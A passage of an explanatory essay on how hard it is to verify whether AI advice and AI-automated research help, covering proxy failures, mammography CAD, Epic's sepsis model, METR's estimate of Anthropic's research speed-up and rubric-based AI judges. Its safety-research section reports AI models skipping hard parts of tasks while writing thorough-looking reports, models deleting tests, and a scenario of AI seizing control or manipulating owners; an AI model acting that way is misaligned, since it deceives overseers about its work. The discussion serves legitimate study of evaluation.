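These cases probably make proxies look worse than they are. Researchers tend to study a proxy when they already doubt it, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than an expected success. Suppose 80 of 100 proxies predict real outcomes, and researchers publish 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures. Readers would see 8 successes and 12 failures and conclude that most proxies fail. Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, to publish good scores rather than trials that found no effect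 on profit.

So the water-filter company's directors can't use the table to estimate how likely their own measure is to fail. But the table suggests they should be most suspicious of a score that has risen since they started using AI, because both the Turkish students and Google's model improved on the measure people were watching while doing worse on the one that mattered.

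## What happens when errors take years to show

A company that distrusts its early scores can wait for real outcomes and change course if those outcomes are bad. This works for a supermarket's weekly forecasts. When outcomes take longer or decisions are rarer, the company may learn too little to act on, or learn of the problem only after most of the damage is done.

### How long a company would have to wait

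Suppose half of the water-filter company's strategic decisions have succeeded in the past, and AI advice raises this to 55 percent. The directors want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and only a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where there is none. They need this many decisions:

Decisions needed = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. At 20 strategic decisions a year, reaching 783 would take 39 years, and the directors would then wait a few more years for the last outcomes.

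Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the company knows its old success rate exactly, that every decision clearly succeeds or fails, that one outcome doesn't affect another, and that neither the AI nor the market changes in 39 years. If the company had to estimate the old rate from similar decisions made without AI, it would need about 1,565 decisions in each group. But large differences show up much sooner. If AI raised the success rate to 70 percent, 47 decisions would be enough, and the company makes that many in under two and a half years. So the directors could find out that the advice was much better or much worse than what they had before, but they would probably never find out that it was slightly worse.

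A lender that uses AI to decide on 1,000 loans a month has the opposite problem. Suppose the AI gets 15 percent of decisions wrong, the lender's staff used to get 10 percent wrong, and a mistake takes 24 months to show. The lender makes 50 extra mistakes a month, or 1,200 before it learns how the first loans turned out. After that, it needs only about ten more days of outcomes to detect the difference. This assumes the system doesn't change and nobody notices early signs of trouble. In practice, signs such as missed payments would give some warning.

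The lender could limit the damage by giving the AI only 100 loans a month at first. It would need the outcomes of about 316 loans to detect the difference, which would take roughly 27 months. By then, the AI would have made about 136 extra mistakes. Using the AI for every loan would have shown the difference only about three months sooner. But if the AI had been better than the staff, the lender would have missed most of the benefit for more than two years by starting small.

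### Mammography software, 1998 to 2015

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software much older than today's AI. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether they need a closer look. The FDA approved it in 1998. The early studies in its favor were laboratory tests on selected scans, which measured how many known cancers the software marked. They didn't show whether radiologists who used it would find more cancers in ordinary practice.

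Radiologists were slow to adopt computer-aided detection (CAD) until insurers paid more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on less than 5 percent of US screening mammograms in 2001. Congress required Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised the payment. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

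The first large study of CAD in ordinary American practice appeared in 2007, nine years after approval. Its lead researcher, Joshua Fenton, told the US National Institutes of Health that CAD had spread rapidly before anyone did a large review of it. Seven of the 43 facilities in the study had started using CAD. Out of every 1,000 women screened at those seven, radiologists called back 101 for more tests before CAD and 132 after it. Biopsies rose from about 15 to 18, and cancers found stayed at about 4.

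Fenton and colleagues repeated the study on a larger scale in 2011 (summarized in NEJM Clinician), and Lehman and colleagues published another study in 2015. The table compares results without and with CAD.

| Study | Mammograms | Share of cancers caught | Share of women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 429,345 | 80.4% without, 84.0% with | 10.1% without, 13.2% with |
| 2011 | 1.6 million | No change | 8.4% without, 8.9% with |
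| 2015 | 625,625 | 87.3% without, 85.3% with | 9.1% without, 8.7% with |

Chance could explain the differences in the share of cancers caught. By 2015 the extra callbacks had disappeared too, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD worked as well as its strongest supporters believed, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found.

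Waiting for outcomes took up little of the nine years, because the researchers followed each woman for only about a year after her mammogram. The rarity of cancer was a bigger obstacle. The 31,186 mammograms read with CAD in the 2007 study included only 156 from women who turned out to have cancer, and the researchers estimated that they would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on cancers caught. The technology also changed as clinics moved from film to digital images, and defenders of CAD could argue that radiologists in the early studies were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues tested this argument by leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results didn't change.

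Some evidence favored CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized British trial from 2008, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it. But American clinics were mostly paying to add CAD to a radiologist's reading, and the large American studies found no benefit from that.

Clinics kept adopting CAD after the 2007 study. By 2012, they used it on 83 percent of the screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. In 2015, Medicare was still paying about $7 per mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. The total was over $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it.

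### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Epic released its sepsis model, which turned out to miss two thirds of cases. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and the main evidence of its accuracy was Epic's own. In this case outcomes were available quickly, because sepsis usually develops within hours or days and each hospital's records show which patients were treated for it.

The best-known outside test needed only about ten months of records from one health system, ending in October 2019, but it wasn't published until 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the model raised alerts for 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalizations. Only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis, and doctors were already promptly treating most of the patients who did. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who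 had not received antibiotics in time, so it might have helped about one in 38 of the patients it flagged.

Epic and the researchers disagreed about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not adjusted the model to their own patients.

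Later tests partly supported Epic's second point. One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the model's result in the 2021 test was 63 percent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with results from 47 to 83 percent. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's result, good or bad, and had to run its own test.

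Epic did replace the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on the new version began in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, so it is unclear how much the study influenced the change. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and started advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

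The first large independent test of the new version came out more than three years after that version was released. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. On the measure above, the new model scored 82 to 92 percent and the old one 65 to 84 percent. When the new model was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly double the old model's share.

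In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old version, compared with 95 that used the new one. Some users of the old version may have stopped paying attention to its alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the original sent so many that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

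Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new model saves lives, but researchers have studied this question for another Epic alert, which warns when a patient is getting worse. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of a system that used this alert to call an emergency team automatically. Fewer patients died after the system was introduced, although this association doesn't prove that the alerts caused the drop.

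CAD and the Epic model are well known because they disappointed people, so they don't show how often this happens. In both cases, outcomes were available years before anyone had collected and compared enough of them to evaluate the tools. A company that enters Brazil faces that delay in addition to waiting three years for its accounts.

### A trial during the rollout

Before AI became routine in Swedish breast screening, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in the country's public screening program to have their scans read either with AI or in the usual way, by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the AI sorted scans by risk. One radiologist read the low- and medium-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's help.

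The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. Even with so many women, the plausible range ran from no difference to 50 percent more cancers found with AI. Still, the analysis showed that AI was unlikely to be missing many cancers that the usual method would catch.

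Results from more of the trial were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

The number of cancers found is still an imperfect measure, since some of them might never have made the woman ill. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a scan has seemed clear, but researchers have to wait for these to appear. The latest MASAI results show 12 percent fewer of them with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was meant to check that AI was not meaningfully worse, and the results showed that it wasn't. The share of cancers caught at screening was 6.7 percentage points higher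 with AI, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 percent in both groups. These results don't show whether fewer women die of breast cancer, which would take much longer to learn.

By the time the interval cancers were counted, the software had changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared it with version 2.1 on old Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the older one. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45 percent with both versions. The MASAI results are therefore probably still a fair guide to the newer version, but it took another study to find that out.

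MASAI tested much better software than CAD, so its results don't show that a trial would have supported using CAD. A similar trial in 1998 would probably have found that CAD was not helping, before insurers paid for it for years. But Sweden can run such a trial because it screens tens of thousands of women in much the same way. The water-filter company makes only 20 decisions a year, so even if it assigned them at random, it could still know very little after a decade.

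### After everyone has adopted it

METR had trouble testing AI on programmers once many of them no longer wanted to work without it, and a later study of CAD could have had the same problem. Lehman and colleagues studied 271 radiologists, 82 of whom never used CAD between 2003 and 2009. If the study had started in 2012, when clinics used CAD on 83 percent of screening mammograms, it would have included far fewer radiologists who never used CAD, and those few might have been unusual in other ways.

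The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study had a similar problem. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have been to run the old and new models without showing doctors the alerts, but they couldn't do this because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

Live alerts can also distort the result. The study counted patients as having sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and only 20 have sepsis. If the alerts lead doctors to test and treat another 10 of them who are ill for other reasons, the records may show 30 correct alerts. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model arrived. This suggests that switching models didn't distort the rates, but all four health systems had already been using the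 old model's alerts, so it doesn't show what the rates would have been without any alerts.

### Whether people lose the skill

An organization that wants to stop using AI needs people who can still do the work. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will run short of such people because juniors no longer get the practice. Experienced people may also lose skill. The best evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel.

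A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

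A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
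|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may therefore do worse without AI while they are used to having it, and then recover. If so, a sudden system failure would be more dangerous than a planned return to working without AI.

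But the Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a lasting loss. The plausible range for the experienced doctors runs from about 23 percent, a decline nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31 percent, a rise. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. And doctors look for growths many times a week, while a manager who stopped analyzing foreign markets for three years would have far fewer chances to get back into practice.

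People may also rely too much on a tool while using it. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. They also found that radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3 percent of cancers when using it and 89.6 percent when not, but they advise caution because these radiologists were only part of the sample.

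### Who pays and who measures

Payment rules can keep a tool in use after evidence against it has been published. A clinic that read 10,000 mammograms a year would have lost $70,000 a year by switching CAD off if Medicare paid for all of them, and at least $200,000 if private insurers paid at their higher rate. Its radiologists could accept the 2015 study's findings and still have a financial reason to leave CAD on. Medicare couldn't stop paying, because Congress had required it to cover CAD.

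Replacing a tool also takes work. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had to train the new model on its own past patients. They also couldn't copy one another's alert settings, because catching 60 percent of cases meant raising an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 in one system and 37 in another. A hospital that wanted to switch needed people who could do this work, and might be tied to its supplier by a contract or the cost of moving its records. More than 100 organizations still had the old model in 2025, but nobody has published how many kept it for these reasons.

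The harder problem may be that nobody was responsible for measuring the results. The FDA had approved CAD, Medicare paid for it, its makers sold it and radiologists used it, but none of them had to find out whether it helped women in ordinary practice. CAD had been on the market for seven years by 2005, when the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, said that more information was needed to draw conclusions about its effect. University researchers eventually found the answer using cancer registries that the National Cancer Institute had been funding for other reasons. The sepsis model had no such registry, and its best-known test happened because researchers at one hospital decided to look through their own records.

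More hospitals now say they test their predictive models, but strategy advice has no registry or body of researchers tracking it. At the water-filter company, someone would have to compare the Brazil memo's forecasts with the accounts three years from now. The manager who ordered the memo has little reason to volunteer. If the directors want the comparison, they should assign it to someone else before the company enters Brazil, and make sure that person's successor knows about it.

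## Handing open-ended research to AI

A computer can check some research results within a day, but others leave people as unsure as the water-filter company's directors are about Brazil, perhaps for as long. AI produced a famous result of each kind in autumn 2026.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would have needed more than six months to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks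 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People still had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof made no improper assumptions, but that takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), nobody knew in early October what the new system did. Laboratory experiments may reveal its function, but learning whether it is useful could take much longer, and many bacterial enzymes turn out to have little practical use.

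People also disagree about how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, The New York Times (September 2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

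There is a similar question about the proof, because Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way. That guidance doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding how much research it can hand over to AI. A result that needed an expert's guidance is evidence that AI can assist with research, but only weak evidence that it can do the research on its own.

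### Choosing what to study

Mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, so they didn't need AI to identify it as a problem worth solving. Most researchers have no list of agreed problems and must choose their own questions. If they choose badly, the main loss is the better project they would have done instead, which they never see. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these choices because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

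Researchers do judge ideas before anyone carries them out, for example when they award grants. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) tested how well this works in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, specialists in language processing scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and others generated by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the experts' ideas.

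For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other specialists then reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of the idea. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more from their pre-experiment levels than scores for the experts' ideas did, on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The AI's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

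With only 43 projects, these results are better evidence that the AI's early lead was misleading than that the experts' ideas were superior. But a laboratory that picked projects by their early scores would have favored the AI's ideas and gained nothing by it. Finding this out took at least 4,300 hours of skilled work. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions of short papers, and the study didn't track whether other researchers later found the work useful.

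Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and today's models may well have better ideas. But they may still be weak at choosing questions, as Hall and Myers found newer models to be in political science. Nobody seems to have repeated the execution study with a current model. If AI makes experiments cheap to carry out, repeating the study could cost a fraction of what the original did, at least in fields where experiments run on computers.

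### Research speed at Anthropic

METR tried to measure AI's effect on research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and had to rely heavily on judgment even though it had far more access than outsiders usually get. An AI company should be one of the easiest places to measure this effect, because much of its research has the same purpose, to make models better, and it can score every new model on the same benchmarks.

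METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team did not test the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

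Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than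 its rivals' are.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

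Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that they also covered METR's reasons for crediting most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

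That reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would be valuable to a rival. But the redactions mean the public must trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

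### When the exact number matters

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the company reaches this threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.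 Cotra reads the later assessment as showing that the company has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so no public measurement can show whether the company is above or below 2. The evidence was even weaker in the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

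Staff impressions and output counts give much larger numbers than the benchmark trend, partly because they describe different things:

| Estimated increase | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | Staff's sense of how much faster they work with the best internal model | Informal polls, reported by Brinsa |
| 8 times | Code each contributor adds per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* |
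| More than 2 times | Researchers' effective output, inferred from the amount of code | Kwa (2026) |
| About 10 times | Researchers' speed, inferred from how fast models improve | Cotra |
| About 2 times | How fast models improve on well-specified tasks | METR |

The staff voted in the polls by reacting to messages with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Kwa, a METR researcher, gets "more than 2 times" by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

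Cotra's estimate works backward from a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra assumes that computing power and better methods each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computer time for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so progress on methods rises only with the square root of researchers' work, and tripling it takes nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that it would take about 10 times as much work.

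This is close to the 12 from the polls, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot. If models were improving only 1.3 times as fast, methods would have to improve 1.6 times as fast, and researchers would need about 2.6 times as much work. If models were improving 3 times as fast, researchers would need 25 times as much. METR would not have been surprised by either starting figure.

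People who had studied the subject for years guessed lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for the claim to be true, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having staff who, without AI, could fit four hours of work into each hour, meetings included. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks the faster pace was already obvious and that people who found it surprising were mistaken. He may be right, but if informed people can disagree this much about the same company, none of them has a good way to measure what AI is doing for its research.

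All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding as significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. Anthropic staff were also mostly using AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

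### Randomizing the model

A randomized trial would avoid some of these problems. But METR's attempt to compare programmers with and without AI became unreliable, mainly because many of them refused to work without it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). A later pilot avoided this by giving everyone AI and randomizing which model they got.

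METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

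METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back the jobs on which they most wanted help. The result also did not depend on participants' guesses about their own productivity, because METR measured how fast the script ran. METR could repeat the comparison whenever a better model appears to see how quickly the advantage grows.

The 1.8 figure compares two models with each other rather than with unaided work, so it isn't comparable to METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast. It also comes from one task with an unusually good measure of success. The trial would give a high score to a researcher who spent a day doubling the speed of a script that runs once a month, even though most of that day was wasted. To test the choice of task as well, METR would have to let participants decide what to work on and then judge their decisions, which would raise the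 same difficulty it had when it scored AI-designed evaluations.

### Safety research

A wrong result in AI safety research can look exactly like good news, whereas a company that trains a worse model than it expected will usually see this in the model's scores.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models hide a dangerous behavior. A good test catches 9 of the 10, a poor one catches 3, and neither raises false alarms. The good test passes 91 models, including one dangerous one. The poor test passes 97, including seven. If an AI agent designed the poor test, the results would be more reassuring than the good test's, and nobody could tell from those results alone that the test was worse.

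In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described giving AI this kind of work. Greenblatt's impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing it well, especially where the work was hard to check. Projects seemed to be going well, but later turned out to have achieved much less than it had appeared.

In one small project, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" tends not to infer "B is A", and then to test some further questions. The model often skipped substantial parts of the work or did less than the instructions required, and didn't mention this in its report. It tended to skip the harder parts, which a program couldn't easily check. Its reports often looked thorough because they contained long lists of what it had done, but when Greenblatt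 asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. Opus 4.6 was significantly better but still had the problem. On conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, Greenblatt thought the models were barely trying.

Greenblatt thinks the most likely cause of this, rather than sabotage, is training on hard-to-check tasks with poor grading, which rewarded models for leaving out parts they might visibly get wrong and not disclosing the omission. Greenblatt infers this from the models' behavior and has not tested it. Christiano predicted something similar in 2019 about systems trained to score well.

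The evidence is one person's experience, mostly with two models from one company. Greenblatt's use was also unusual: agents worked on very difficult projects for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects much less of this behavior in ordinary programming with a person watching closely. Other people told Greenblatt that the overselling was milder in OpenAI's Codex, but that Codex was less competent at loosely specified work. There is no count of how often any of this happened, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

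Many people at AI companies think that current models are well aligned, meaning that they really try to do what people ask. A researcher commenting on Greenblatt's post argued that models generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't deliberately cover them up. The commenter saw some good news in this, because a few years ago careful people expected models this capable to behave worse. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, was less sure that they don't deliberately cover them up, and thought the good news was real but fairly small.

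They disagreed less than this suggests, because the commenter also didn't think current AI was aligned enough to automate alignment research. An AI that admits mistakes when asked helps a researcher who suspects that something is missing from a report. It helps less when someone has delegated a hundred projects and has no particular reason to ask about any of them, though asking about all of them every time would take little effort. Having other AI systems review the work is another possible remedy, but it has its own problems.

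### Whether commercial effort will help

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that safety researchers share this problem with everyone who wants to automate research or other skilled work, since they all have to tell good output from bad. He expects evaluation problems to slow down research that makes AI more powerful as well as research that makes it safe. He also argues that if these problems hold back automation across the economy, companies will work hard to solve them, and safety researchers can use the solutions.

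The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that most work doesn't need anyone to evaluate it in advance. If a model cheats by deleting the tests its code was meant to pass, the code doesn't work and people notice. A company with a bad head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. People must judge some work before using it, such as bridge designs and alignment research, because failure is distant and catastrophic, but Byrnes thinks such work is more of an edge case.

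Carlsmith had already pointed out that outcomes such as profit are slow to arrive and provide few training examples. Byrnes answered that people reached the moon without having trained on moon missions, and that an AI system that could plan well enough would likewise not need thousands of completed business ventures to learn from.

Byrnes imagines giving such a system $100,000 and promising it a reward if its owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before giving the reward, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or anything else suspicious. The owner never has to judge any of the system's individual decisions. Byrnes argues that companies could automate the economy this way and make trillions of dollars without getting any better at evaluation, until the systems became powerful enough to seize control.

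The scheme depends on an AI that can already plan over years, wants the reward, and can't yet steal it or manipulate its owner. Byrnes admits that this combination is rather implausible for a system able to make $1 billion on its own, and suggests imagining a smaller project. Nobody has shown that the scheme works for a smaller project either. People also notice failures less reliably than the examples imply. They soon notice when a company has no customers, but American clinics used mammography software for years without learning that it wasn't helping.

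But that second weakness partly supports Byrnes's conclusion. A business can miss many mediocre decisions and still make money, so it has limited reason to pay for better ways to find them, but a safety researcher may need to find the one dangerous model that passed evaluation. Companies could therefore solve as much of the evaluation problem as they need for profit and leave unsolved the part that matters most for safety.

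The evidence for Carlsmith's prediction is mixed so far. The effort he predicted exists, at least at Anthropic, but by Leike's account it brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. If METR is roughly right, the company has sped up the research that makes its models more capable without first solving the problem. Benchmarks measure that research imperfectly, but safety research has no measure as good. Greenblatt suspects that the overselling currently hurts safety work only modestly more than capabilities work, and expects the difference to grow as companies fix the faults their customers notice.

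For projects about as difficult for the AI and as hard to check as those in the April post, Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear. But Greenblatt thought something similar was very likely to persist on the hardest tasks to check, where experts often disagree and judging the work may be nearly as difficult as doing it.

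In April 2027, someone could test the first two forecasts by giving the latest models similar projects and counting the parts they skip without saying so. The last forecast will be much harder to test, because experts who can't agree on whether a piece of research is good will also struggle to agree on whether the AI that wrote it made it sound better than it was.

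## Whether checking can be made cheap enough

Experts who can't agree on whether a piece of advice is good can often agree on some of the things it should contain. In the cheapest new way of checking AI's work, an expert lists these things once, and another AI model compares each answer with the list.

### Rubrics and AI judges

The list is called a rubric, and the model that applies it is an AI judge. For example, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 realistic questions in law and finance, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Every criterion is a statement that is true or false of an answer, with a weight from −10 for a severe error to 10 for something essential. The judge decides which statements are true, and a program calculates the score:

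Score = total weight of the true criteria ÷ total of the positive weights

A rubric for the Brazil memo might give 9 points for estimating demand from actual sales, 4 for the correct import duty, and 3 for each of five easy items, such as naming competitors or mentioning the exchange rate. A memo that lacks only the demand estimate scores 19 out of 28. If a memo has a sound demand estimate and the right duty but none of the easy items, it scores 13, although the directors would probably learn more from it.

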